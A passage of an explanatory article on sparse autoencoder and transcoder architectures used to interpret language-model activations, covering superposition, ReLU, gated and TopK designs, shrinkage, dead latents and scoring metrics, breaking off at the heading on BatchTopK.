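# Sparse autoencoder and transcoder architectures: how they differ and what each trades away

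## What a sparse autoencoder does and how its output is scored

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that represents the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, as a short list of active units. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain what trained networks compute internally, train these autoencoders because the larger network's own units are hard to interpret. A transcoder is a related network that predicts a layer's output from its input. Both come in many designs, most of which were developed to fix a fault in an earlier one.

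### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector of numbers called an activation. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a feed-forward block that processes each token separately and whose hidden units are called neurons. Both blocks add their outputs to the residual stream, a running vector that passes through all the layers. An autoencoder can attach at any of these places. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that the residual stream contains the information accumulated so far. The output of an attention block or an MLP shows only what that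 block contributes.

Interpreting a model one neuron at a time mostly fails because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

One explanation starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents each feature (a property of the text, such as "is written in French") as a direction in the space of activations. The activation is then a sum of these directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the features may be complicated functions of the text, and that only the step from feature values to the activation is linear.

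A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for at most 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which is called superposition. When one feature is present, every feature whose direction overlaps with its own also appears faintly present. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning absent from most tokens, because overlapping features then seldom occur together and a nonlinear function can filter out the faint signals.

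Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case of superposition, in which two features share one dimension. The first feature adds 1 to the activation and the second subtracts 1. A nonlinear readout that treats a positive activation as the first feature and a negative one as the second is wrong only when both features are present and cancel. If each feature is independently present on 1% of tokens, this readout recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout recovers half, no matter how rare the features are.

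Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition. Their toy network had two dimensions for five features. When the features were dense, it represented only the two most important. When they were sparse, it began to represent additional features, using directions that were not perpendicular. They wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from this to real networks. Neurons that respond to several features are not proof of superposition, since rotating two perpendicular feature directions by 45° makes both neurons respond to both features without it. Superposition is therefore a working hypothesis for full-size language models, and sparse autoencoders rely on that hypothesis.

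### The encoder and the decoder

If activations are sparse sums of directions, one can try to find the directions from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder does this by passing each activation through a much wider layer in which only a few units may be active, and then rebuilding the activation from those few. Two equations describe it:

```
z = σ(W(x − b) + c)      (encoder)
x̂ = Dz + b               (decoder)
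```

Here x is the activation and x̂ is its reconstruction. W is the encoder matrix, with one row for each latent (each unit of the wide layer), and b and c are biases. The activation function σ turns the pre-activations, which are the numbers inside the encoder's outer brackets, into latent activations z. In the original design σ is a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each column of D is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. The columns form the dictionary, and its width is the number of latents.

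In a small example, activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three latents with unit directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart. The biases are zero, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. For the activation x = (0.9, 0.2), the encoder computes the dot product with each direction and gets 0.9, −0.28 and −0.62. The ReLU leaves z = (0.9, 0, 0). The decoder multiplies the first direction by 0.9, so x̂ = (0.9, 0). One latent is active, so L0 is 1 for this token. The reconstruction differs from x by (0, 0.2), a squared error of 0.04, or about 5% of the squared length of x.

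Features interfere when two are present at once. Suppose the activation is the sum of the first two directions, (0.5, 0.87). The dot products are now 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the first two latents fire at half the correct strength, and the squared error rises to 0.25 with an L0 of 2. If all three features are present equally, their directions sum to zero. Shi and colleagues observe that, in this same arrangement, no decoder can then distinguish all three features being present from none being present.

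Real dictionaries are far larger and sparser. For example, a dictionary might have 65,536 latents, with 50 of them (about 0.08%) active on a given token. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from their one-layer model, whose MLP had 512 neurons.

Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make a loss small. In the original recipe the loss has two terms:

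```
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁
```

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a coefficient λ that the experimenter picks. Ideally the loss would penalise the number of active latents, but that count is not differentiable, so gradient descent cannot reduce it directly. The L1 penalty is a substitute, but it makes the autoencoder underestimate latent activations, a bias known as shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) explains that training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the latent activations tiny and the decoder directions long. The usual way to prevent this is to hold every column of D at length 1.

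The encoder is deliberately weak. It is a single linear map followed by a ReLU, whereas classical sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every input and can recover more. Bricken and colleagues chose the simpler encoder partly because it scales to billions of activations. They were also concerned that an iterative solver might recover features that the model itself cannot access. The simple encoder has roughly the power of one of the model's own MLP layers, which makes this less likely. The argument is sensible, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who also make it, leave it to be tested empirically.

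Many papers, including Bricken's and Rajamanoharan's, call the autoencoder's units "features", which causes a good deal of confusion. These units are latents, parts of the autoencoder that anyone can inspect, whereas a feature is something that the language model supposedly represents. An evaluation has to test whether a given latent corresponds to a feature.

### Scores for sparsity and fidelity

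L0 measures sparsity: it is the number of latents active on a token, averaged over many tokens. A lower L0 means a sparser description.

The plainest measure of fidelity is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU. It divides the mean squared reconstruction error by the variance of the activations:

```
FVU = mean ‖x − x̂‖² / mean ‖x − x̄‖²
```

where x̄ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an autoencoder that returned x̄ for every token would have an FVU of 1. Some papers report explained variance, which is 1 minus FVU.

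Loss recovered measures fidelity by its effect on the language model. The experimenter runs the model, replaces the activation at the chosen place with the reconstruction, and lets the remaining layers carry on. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define the score as

```
loss recovered = (H_rec − H_zero) / (H_orig − H_zero)
```

H is the model's cross-entropy loss, its average error in predicting the next token. H_orig is the loss with the original activation, H_rec with the reconstruction, and H_zero with the activation set to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a reconstruction of all zeros scores 0.

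Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the reconstruction raises it to 2.2, and zeroing the activation raises it to 12.0. Loss recovered is then 0.98. The score is this high largely because zeroing the activation damages the model so much, which makes the denominator large. Some researchers replace the activation with its mean instead, which does less damage. If that gave a loss of 5.0, the same autoencoder would score 0.93. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same baseline.

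FVU and loss recovered can also disagree. Squared error weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it, but later layers may make little use of that variation. An autoencoder could therefore improve its FVU by capturing variance that hardly affects the output, or lose a small component that strongly affects it.

Neither score measures how much of the dictionary is in use. A dead latent has stopped firing on any input, so it adds nothing to the reconstruction, and training rarely revives it. Bricken and colleagues addressed this by "resampling" during training, periodically resetting the encoder weights of silent latents to match activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. Shi and colleagues report that only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in one dictionary for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet were live. A width quoted without the live share may therefore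 overstate the dictionary's usable capacity.

A single pair of L0 and FVU values is also weak evidence about a design, because almost any autoencoder can reconstruct more accurately by activating more latents. Researchers usually train a series of autoencoders at different sparsity settings (different values of λ, in the original recipe) and plot fidelity against L0. A design's sparsity-fidelity frontier is the best fidelity it reaches at each L0. One design beats another on this measure if it reconstructs better at every L0 in the range of interest. Karvonen and colleagues recommend covering L0 from 20 to 200 with directly comparable baselines. Many other scores also change with sparsity, so when designs are compared at only one setting, a difference caused by L0 can look like a difference in design.

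### Why low error at a given L0 became the goal

Most papers introducing new designs since 2023 have reported a better frontier between L0 and squared error as their main result. The reasoning comes from the superposition hypothesis. If activations are sparse sums of feature directions, a dictionary that contains those directions can reconstruct activations accurately with few active latents, while a dictionary of unrelated directions should need more latents or make larger errors. Sparsity also makes inspection practical, since a person can look through 50 active latents but not 50,000. L0 and squared error come straight from the activations, so computing them doesn't require a list of the language model's true features, which nobody has.

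Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to guide their training runs but reported finding none that was satisfactory. They tried the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data, but it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. Runs with an L0 in the hundreds and a low error could score better on this measure than much sparser runs. They instead combined reconstruction error with manual inspection, counts of how often latents fired, and tests on toy models whose features they knew.

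A dictionary can score well on the frontier without showing how activations resemble one another. In an extreme case described by Karvonen and colleagues, an autoencoder of unlimited width could devote one latent to each activation it will ever receive. Its L0 would be 1 and its error zero, which no other design could beat, but it would only be a lookup table. Because each latent would stand for a single activation, the list of active latents would reveal nothing about what different activations have in common.

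A milder version of the problem with infinite dictionaries occurs at ordinary widths. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Makelov and co-workers in which the data come from just two clusters in 100 dimensions, so the right answer is two latents. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents achieves a lower combined reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two. When a dictionary has spare latents, splitting one feature among many of them can therefore lower the training loss even if the data have no finer structure. The sparsity penalty can also favour a related distortion called absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on inputs where a more specific latent already represents the general feature.

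Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the frontier is "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an autoencoder, which seems about right. Very poor reconstruction at a reasonable L0 means that the latents leave out much of the activation. But a small lead on the frontier is weak evidence that one design produces better latents than another.

### Four choices that separate the designs

The named designs are variations on the two equations above, and four choices distinguish them. The first is the activation function σ, which determines which pre-activations are kept. The second is how the design enforces sparsity, through either a penalty in the loss or a fixed budget of active latents. The third is whether the loss compares the activation with its reconstruction or the model's output with and without the reconstruction in place. The fourth is the network's input and target. An autoencoder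 predicts its own input, while a transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output.

These choices are largely independent, so one design can reuse parts of another. Matryoshka autoencoders, for instance, use BatchTopK's activation function and change only the loss. The transcoder design specifies the network's input and target output, but not its activation function or sparsity rule.

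| Design | Activation function | Source of sparsity | What the loss compares | Reads → predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU | L1 penalty on latent activations | Activation and reconstruction | Activation → same activation |
| Gated | ReLU for the magnitude, times a separate on/off gate | L1 penalty on the gate's positive pre-activations | Activation and reconstruction, plus a second reconstruction from the gate's pre-activations | Activation → same activation |
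| TopK | Keeps the k largest pre-activations of each token | Fixed number k per token | Activation and reconstruction, plus a term that trains dead latents on the remaining error | Activation → same activation |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest pre-activations across a batch of tokens | Fixed average number per token | As TopK | Activation → same activation |
| JumpReLU | Passes a pre-activation only above a threshold learned for each latent | Penalty on L0, with approximate gradients | Activation and reconstruction | Activation → same activation |
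| Matryoshka | As BatchTopK | As BatchTopK | Activation and several reconstructions, each from a larger nested part of the dictionary | Activation → same activation |
| End-to-end | ReLU in the original version | L1 penalty in the original version | Model's output with and without the reconstruction; optionally later activations too | Activation → same activation |
| Per-layer transcoder | ReLU in the original version | Open: penalty or fixed number | MLP's true output and predicted output | MLP input → output of the same MLP |
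| Skip transcoder | Open; a linear path from input to output runs beside the latents | Open | As per-layer transcoder | MLP input → output of the same MLP |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Open | Open | True and predicted outputs of several MLPs | Residual stream at one layer → MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones |

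## ReLU and gated autoencoders: the sparsity penalty and its bias

The ReLU autoencoder is the oldest of these designs, and researchers compared many of the later ones with it. Its main fault is that the L1 penalty, which limits how many latents fire, also makes their activations too small. The gated autoencoder, from April 2024, keeps an L1 penalty but applies it only to the part of the encoder that determines which latents fire.

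### The original recipe

The L1 penalty stands in for L0 because gradient descent can't minimize L0 directly. Each latent adds 0 to L0 if it is inactive and 1 if it is active, however weakly. L0 is flat except at the jump between these values, so its gradient is zero and gives no direction to move in. The L1 penalty has the same slope at every positive activation, so it keeps pushing a weak latent all the way to zero. A squared penalty would not, because its slope shrinks with the activation.

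The L1 penalty grows with activation size, so a latent active at 10 adds ten times as much to the penalty as a latent active at 1, although L0 counts each of them once. *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders* mentions tanh as another substitute for L0. Tanh levels off at 1 for large activations, so it comes closer to counting active latents.

Two papers from autumn 2023 established the recipe. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) treated the search for features in a small Pythia model as sparse dictionary learning, an older problem. Bricken and colleagues studied their one-layer model in more detail. One of the authors scored 162 latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median latent scored 12 out of 14, while the median neuron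 scored 0, meaning that he could not form even a hypothesis about it. Loss recovered was 79% for their main dictionary, which had 4,096 latents, and 94.5% for one with 131,072.

The latents were much less specific when they fired weakly. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens. When its activation was above 5, 98% of the tokens were Arabic, but when it was barely active, only 25% were. Bricken and colleagues suggested that a latent could behave inconsistently at low activations if its direction was slightly off.

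In April 2024, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) changed the recipe. The original version held every decoder column at length 1. The new version lets the lengths vary and includes them in the penalty:

```
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖
```

where dᵢ is the decoder column of latent i. Halving zᵢ and doubling the length of dᵢ now changes neither term, so training cannot evade the penalty this way and the constraint is no longer needed. After training, one can divide each column by its length and multiply the matching encoder weights and bias by the same number. This gives an autoencoder with identical outputs and columns of length 1.

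The team also raised λ from zero to its final value over the first 5% of training, and rescaled the activations so that a given λ would have roughly the same effect on models of different sizes. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training (meaning they had not fired for 10 million samples), so the team stopped using resampling. Dictionaries of several million latents trained without trouble, whereas the 2023 setup had often produced many dead or nearly identical latents at large widths. The team believed that the new penalty mattered most, but it had not tested every change separately and had aimed only to lower the training loss.

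### Shrinkage

The bias of the L1 penalty is easiest to see with one latent. Suppose the activation is a single positive number x, and the latent, whose decoder direction has length 1, reconstructs it as z. The loss and its minimum are:

```
loss       = (x − z)² + λz
slope in z = −2(x − z) + λ = 0
z          = x − λ/2      (or 0, if x is below λ/2)
```

With x = 3 and λ = 1, the loss is lowest at z = 2.5. The squared error there is 0.25 and the penalty is 2.5, for a total of 2.75. A perfect reconstruction would have a loss of 3, all of it from the penalty. Because the underestimate minimizes the loss, longer training will not remove it. The reduction is always λ/2, so weak activations shrink by a larger proportion. An activation of 3 shrinks by 17%, while an activation of 1 shrinks by half.

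Anthropic's revised penalty has the same bias. It penalizes zᵢ‖dᵢ‖, the size of the latent's contribution to the reconstruction, and in the one-latent case that contribution is still λ/2 too small. Anthropic listed shrinkage among the areas that still needed improvement.

With a ReLU latent, no choice of λ removes weak false activations without also shrinking the strong true ones. In the example, an encoder with a weight of 1 and a bias of −λ/2 computes the optimal z. If interference from other features gives the latent an input of 0.8 on tokens where its own feature is absent, then with λ = 1 it fires on those tokens at 0.3. To stop this, λ must rise to 1.6, which lowers the true activation from 2.5 to 2.2.

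Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a toy case to show that rescaling the latent does not fully correct the bias. The encoder's dot product has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when the feature is absent, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 when it is present. A ReLU with its threshold at 0 gets the true activations right but fires on half of the tokens that lack the feature. Moving the threshold to 1 reduces the false firings to about 16% of those tokens, but the ReLU then measures every activation from 1, so a dot product of 2 yields an activation of 1. Doubling the weights restores that value to 2, but a dot product of 1.5 now yields 1 and one of 2.5 yields 3. These errors arise because a ReLU uses the same number for the point where firing starts and the zero from which it measures strength. Rajamanoharan and colleagues offered this as an intuition and had not tested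 it on a real model.

Anyone training an autoencoder can check for shrinkage with a ratio that Rajamanoharan and colleagues call the relative reconstruction bias:

```
γ = mean ‖x̂‖² / mean (x̂ · x)
```

γ is the number that minimises the squared error when all reconstructions are divided by it. An unbiased autoencoder has γ = 1, and shrinkage pushes γ below 1. In the one-latent example, γ is 2.5/3, or 0.83. Comparing the lengths of x̂ and x directly would be misleading, because an imperfect autoencoder's reconstructions have a smaller mean squared length than its inputs even when it has no bias.

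For the residual stream at layer 20 of Google's Gemma-7B, a ReLU autoencoder with an L0 of 46 had a γ of 0.87, while one with a stronger penalty and an L0 of 10 had a γ of 0.77. Sparser ReLU autoencoders are easier to inspect, but they tend to underestimate their latents' activations more.

### How the gated autoencoder works

A ReLU encoder detects which latents should be active and also estimates how active they are. Detection needs a sparsity penalty, while estimation is only distorted by it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore gave each job its own path through the encoder:

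```
π = W_gate(x − b) + c_gate                      (gate)
m = ReLU(W_mag(x − b) + c_mag)                  (magnitude)
z = m where π is positive, and 0 elsewhere
```

Each latent has a gate pre-activation in π and a magnitude in m. If the gate pre-activation is positive, the latent's activation equals its magnitude. Otherwise, its activation is zero.

A second full encoder matrix would increase the number of parameters by 50%. To avoid this, the design makes each row of W_mag a multiple of the corresponding row of W_gate. The multiplier is exp(rᵢ), where rᵢ is a learned number for latent i, and the exponential keeps it positive. Both paths then project the activation onto the same direction but can differ in scale and bias. This adds only one rescaling number and one bias per latent to the parameters of a ReLU autoencoder of the same width. With these tied weights, a gated encoder is equivalent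 to a single linear layer followed by a JumpReLU, the activation function used in a later design.

In the example with a true input of 3 and a false one of 0.8, a gate bias of −0.8 gives gate pre-activations of 2.2 and 0, so the gate opens only for the true input. If the magnitude path has a multiplier of 1 and no bias, the latent fires at 3, with no shrinkage.

Training is harder than the architecture suggests. An obvious loss would combine the squared error with an L1 penalty on the gate's output, but that output is 0 or 1. It is a step function, so no gradient can pass through it. The actual loss has three terms:

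```
loss = ‖x − x̂‖²  +  λ‖ReLU(π)‖₁  +  ‖x − x̂_aux‖²
x̂_aux = D_frozen ReLU(π) + b_frozen
```

The squared error of the real reconstruction trains the decoder and the magnitudes. No penalty applies to z, so the loss doesn't reward a latent for firing too weakly.

With the reconstruction term alone, nothing would push the gate to be sparse, and its bias would receive no gradient. The L1 term penalises the positive part of the gate's pre-activations. Because these vary smoothly, the penalty can push a gate towards closing.

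Without the auxiliary term, only the sparsity penalty would train the gate's bias, pushing it down even for latents the reconstruction needs. The auxiliary term counters this by penalizing the error in reconstructing x from the positive gate pre-activations. Opening a gate when its latent is useful lowers that error.

The auxiliary reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder and its bias, meaning their current values with gradients blocked. The gate's pre-activations shrink for the same reason that activations in a ReLU autoencoder do. In the example, they are 2.2 where the right value is 3. If gradients from the auxiliary term reached the decoder, it would partly adapt to these shrunken values. Freezing the copy confines the shrinkage to the size of the gate's pre-activations, which isn't used after training.

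Each training step takes 50% more compute for a gated autoencoder than for a ReLU autoencoder of equal width, because the decoder runs twice. Total training time usually increases by much less, since much of it is spent generating or loading the language model's activations. The auxiliary reconstruction is used only during training.

### What the experiments found

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the designs on three language models. They used MLP neuron activations from GELU-1L, a one-layer model. From Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B they used MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, at five layers of Pythia and four of Gemma. They trained each design at a range of penalties and gave the ReLU autoencoders 50% more latents to make up for the extra compute of a gated training step.

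The gated autoencoders had the better frontier between L0 and loss recovered at every site in Pythia-2.8B. In Gemma-7B they won at all but one of the MLP and residual-stream sites. At many sites they needed about half as many active latents for the same loss recovered. The paper's results include some closely matched pairs:

| Site | Design | L0 | Loss recovered | Latents alive | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
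| Pythia-2.8B, MLP output, layer 16 | ReLU | 79.8 | 78.44% | 99.8% | 0.92 |
| | Gated | 38.3 | 78.41% | 98.7% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-7B, residual stream, layer 20 | ReLU | 27.8 | 97.15% | 88.4% | 0.88 |
| | Gated | 12.3 | 97.14% | 97.5% | 1.00 |
| Gemma-7B, residual stream, layer 6 | ReLU | 25.4 | 97.90% | 38.9% | 0.98 |
| | Gated | 4.3 | 97.83% | 97.5% | 1.00 |

The first two pairs support the claim of a twofold saving. The sixfold saving at layer 6 is less convincing, because more than 60% of the ReLU autoencoder's latents were dead. Dead latents were common in the ReLU runs at that layer, so the comparison is partly between a well-trained autoencoder and a badly trained one. The baseline did not use Anthropic's April recipe, which largely prevented dead latents, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap a better-trained ReLU autoencoder would close.

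Part of the saving may also come from how L0 counts latents. ReLU autoencoders tend to have many barely active latents, each of which adds 1 to L0 but very little to the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that pruning these after training would be easy and might narrow the gap.

Removing shrinkage explains only a little of the gated autoencoders' improvement. The researchers froze trained ReLU autoencoders for GELU-1L and trained only a new scale and bias for each latent's magnitude. This corrected the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the gated frontier. Since the frozen autoencoders kept their old directions, most of the gain must come from better encoder or decoder directions.

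To separate the two, the researchers discarded the encoders and used a slower search algorithm to pick latents from each trained dictionary. Gated dictionaries were slightly better at most sparsity levels, but the best ReLU dictionary, from an autoencoder with an L0 of about 99, was comparable to the best gated one. For reconstructions with only 10 active latents, ReLU dictionaries trained at an L0 near 100 beat those trained at an L0 near 10. Plausibly, a strong L1 penalty damages the dictionary itself in a way that later rescaling cannot undo.

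Three ablations, also on GELU-1L, tested parts of the gated design. Letting the auxiliary term train the decoder made the frontier worse, as expected if its shrunken activations distort the dictionary. Removing the per-latent rescaling made it slightly worse, as did untying the two encoder matrices, even though untying adds parameters and compute.

To check whether better reconstruction made the latents harder to interpret, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had five raters judge 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and seven judge 192 from Gemma-7B. Half the latents came from each design, and the raters didn't know which. They marked each latent as interpretable (scored 2), maybe interpretable (1) or not interpretable (0). Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 (p = 0.06). The advantage was largest for MLP outputs, at 0.40, and absent in the residual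 stream, where the estimate was −0.07. Given the small sample, the paper reasonably concludes that gated latents are at least comparably interpretable, and may or may not be better.

The study was also limited because raters looked mainly at the examples on which a latent fired most strongly. A ReLU latent should be at its worst when it fires weakly, as with the Arabic-script latent, so the ratings provide little evidence about the range in which the gate ought to help most.

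### What remains of the case for plain ReLU

A ReLU autoencoder is the simplest design to write and debug. It has one encoder and two loss terms, and no gradients need blocking. It is also continuous, so a small change in the input never makes a latent jump from zero to a large activation. This helps with integrated gradients, a method that credits latents for an output by adding up gradients along a path between two inputs. Jumps along the path make the sum less reliable, a drawback that Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge in their own design.

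A ReLU training step takes less compute than a gated one, but this is a weaker reason to choose ReLU than it seems. In the gated experiments, the ReLU autoencoders were given extra latents to make up the difference in compute, and they still generally did worse. Anthropic's researchers confirmed in the Transformer Circuits Thread that replacing L1 autoencoders with gated or TopK ones brought a significant benefit, and that the two replacements performed about equally well. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues describe how Anthropic's training setup later moved to a learned threshold for each latent. Newer designs can be harder to train, and Decode Research warns of this for JumpReLU in *Training SAEs*, a guide to a training library. But someone who wants an easy design can use TopK, which avoids shrinkage because it also has no L1 penalty. Plain ReLU still makes sense as a baseline, for small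 experiments where simplicity matters more than the best tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction, and for comparison with dictionaries from 2023 and early 2024.

Gated autoencoders still use an L1 penalty, so the experimenter sets λ and learns the resulting L0 only by training. Reaching a chosen L0 can therefore take several runs. In Anthropic's April 2024 results, λ = 5 gave an L0 of 39 for the MLP of a one-layer model, 70 for an MLP in a four-layer model and 33 for that model's residual stream, despite rescaling meant to make λ comparable. In other runs, training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and the L1 term by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%.

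## TopK and BatchTopK: fixing the number of active latents

A TopK autoencoder sets L0 directly, which removes the search for a suitable λ. The experimenter picks a number k, and the encoder keeps each token's k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. Makhzani and Frey proposed such networks in 2013, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI applied them to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). BatchTopK, from later that year, fixes only the average number of active latents, so the number can vary between tokens.

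### The TopK encoder

TopK needs no sparsity penalty, so the main loss is just the reconstruction error:

```
z    = TopK(W(x − b))
loss = ‖x − x̂‖²
```

TopK leaves the decoder unchanged. Since nothing penalizes large activations, it should avoid shrinkage. To check this, Gao and colleagues recorded which latents were active in trained autoencoders, then searched for the values of those latents that minimized the error. The best values tended to be larger than the encoder's for ReLU autoencoders, but were not consistently larger or smaller for TopK. Using the best values closed only part of the gap in error between the two designs, so TopK must also have chosen better latents or learned better directions.

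The encoder does not need the bias c. Omitting it slowed convergence slightly but did not change the final error. Without it, TopK amounts to a threshold set for each token so that exactly k latents pass.

On GPT-2 small, TopK traded off L0 against squared error better than ReLU and about as well as the gated design. Its lead over ReLU grew with dictionary width. TopK also beat the gated autoencoders on the language model's loss. The ReLU baselines had few dead latents, unlike some of those in the gated experiments, which makes this comparison fairer.

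In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) later tested TopK on a larger model, Gemma 2 9B. Their own design, JumpReLU, reconstructed at least as well as TopK and often slightly better. More TopK latents than gated latents fired on over 10% of tokens. Latents this frequent tend to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of about 131,000. Randomly chosen latents from all three designs were similarly interpretable. TopK also needs a partial sort to find the k largest values, which slows training. The team used an approximate search instead, which was much faster and gave similar results.

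A TopK autoencoder is fitted to the k used in training. When Gao and colleagues ran one with a larger k, the error fell slightly at first and then rose a lot. They prevented this by training with two numbers of active latents at once, using the loss L(k) + L(4k)/8, where L(k) is the squared error with k active latents. This method, Multi-TopK, worked over the whole range of numbers of active latents but was slightly worse at k itself.

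### Dead latents and how to prevent them

A latent outside the top k adds nothing to the reconstruction, so the main loss gives it no gradient. If other latents always outrank it, it stays dead. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures.

They used two remedies. The first was to start each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. Training can then move the two apart. The second was an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which asks dead latents to reconstruct whatever the live ones missed:

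```
e    = x − x̂
ê    = reconstruction of e from the 512 dead latents
       with the largest pre-activations
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32)‖e − ê‖²
```

A latent counts as dead here if it has not fired for 10 million tokens. As dead latents learn to represent part of the reconstruction error, some of them activate strongly enough to enter the top k. The auxiliary loss adds only about 10% to the compute, because it reuses the encoder pass from the main loss. Gao and colleagues suggest using a number of dead latents close to half the activation's dimension, and found that neither this number nor the 1/32 weight needed careful tuning. At large scale the auxiliary loss was very occasionally an invalid number, and they set it to zero when this happened to keep the run from collapsing.

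With either remedy, the number of dead latents jumped early in training and then generally fell. An early spike is therefore not a concern unless the count keeps rising. Dead latents are less of a problem in small dictionaries. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which applies TopK to vectors representing whole abstracts of scientific papers, dead latents appeared only at k = 16 and had all revived by the end of training.

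### Scaling laws and the GPT-4 run

Fixing k makes it possible to change the width of the dictionary while L0 stays constant. Gao and colleagues did this for autoencoders trained on GPT-4 and fitted a formula for the error at convergence, with n latents of which k are active:

```
L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k log k + β_n log n + γ log k log n)
          + exp(ζ + η log k)

α = −0.50   β_k = 0.26    β_n = −0.017
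γ = −0.042  ζ = −1.32     η = −0.085
```

L is the FVU. The first term falls as a power of n, and the exponent is β_n + γ log k. The second term does not depend on n, so it is a floor that no amount of width removes. Putting numbers into the formula gives:

| k | Exponent of n | FVU at 131,072 latents | FVU at 1,048,576 latents | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | −0.16 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 128 | −0.22 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

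Extra width helps more when k is larger. Even with eight times as many latents, the k = 32 autoencoder performs worse than the k = 128 one.

The floor surprised Gao and colleagues, since a large enough dictionary can in principle reconstruct anything. They do not claim to understand it fully, but they suspect that activations contain some components with little structure. As the dictionary grew, the error on 768-dimensional random noise fell with an exponent of only −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 activations of the same dimension. A mixture of structured and noisy components would therefore make the curve flatten as the dictionary grows.

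The formula holds only when k is small compared with the activation's dimension. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, and at k = 512 the autoencoders learned many latents that fired on a large share of tokens. This also happened to some extent at k = 256. The autoencoders began to behave like a method that finds the directions of greatest variance, and their latents were noticeably less interpretable.

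Wider autoencoders also take more compute to train. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to converge grew roughly as n^0.65, so doubling the latents requires about 1.6 times as many tokens. If each token also takes twice as much compute to process, the total compute roughly triples. Larger language models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error at the same k.

Gao and colleagues trained their largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations taken five-sixths of the way through the model. Only 7% of its latents were dead, though they ran out of compute before it converged. Its loss recovered was 98.2%, but with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Gao and colleagues prefer this second measure because the zero-ablation baseline inflates loss recovered.

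### How good were the latents?

Gao and colleagues did not treat low error as the goal, and they used three further tests to judge the latents themselves.

One test checked for features that a good dictionary should contain, using 61 yes/no classification tasks on things like sentiment and the language of a text. The score for each task was that of the best simple classifier trained on a single latent. TopK generally did better than ReLU, and wider dictionaries generally did better than narrower ones. The test's weakness is that people chose the tasks, and the model may not use the same categories.

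Another test measured how well simple token patterns could predict when a latent fires, using both recall (the share of real firings that the pattern catches) and precision (the share of predicted firings that are real). Many earlier scores mostly rewarded recall, so a latent that fired at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop" could get a high score from an explanation that covered every use of "stop". TopK's explanations had more than 1.5 times the recall of ReLU's at a similar L0, with slightly lower precision. This fits the idea that TopK removes weak, spurious firings, although token patterns can only capture very simple latents.

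The last test removed one latent at a time and measured how widely the model's predictions changed. The effective share of predictions affected was 10–14%, compared with 60% after removing a single dimension of the residual stream. Assuming the model's own computations are sparse, a narrow effect is a good sign.

The best k depended on the test. Token patterns explained latents better when k was small, but latents had narrower effects when k was larger. Classification improved as k increased, then got worse. At k = 512, scores for both classification and narrowness of effects were poor. Gao and colleagues reported that many random activations, especially in GPT-4, still had no single clear meaning.

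### BatchTopK

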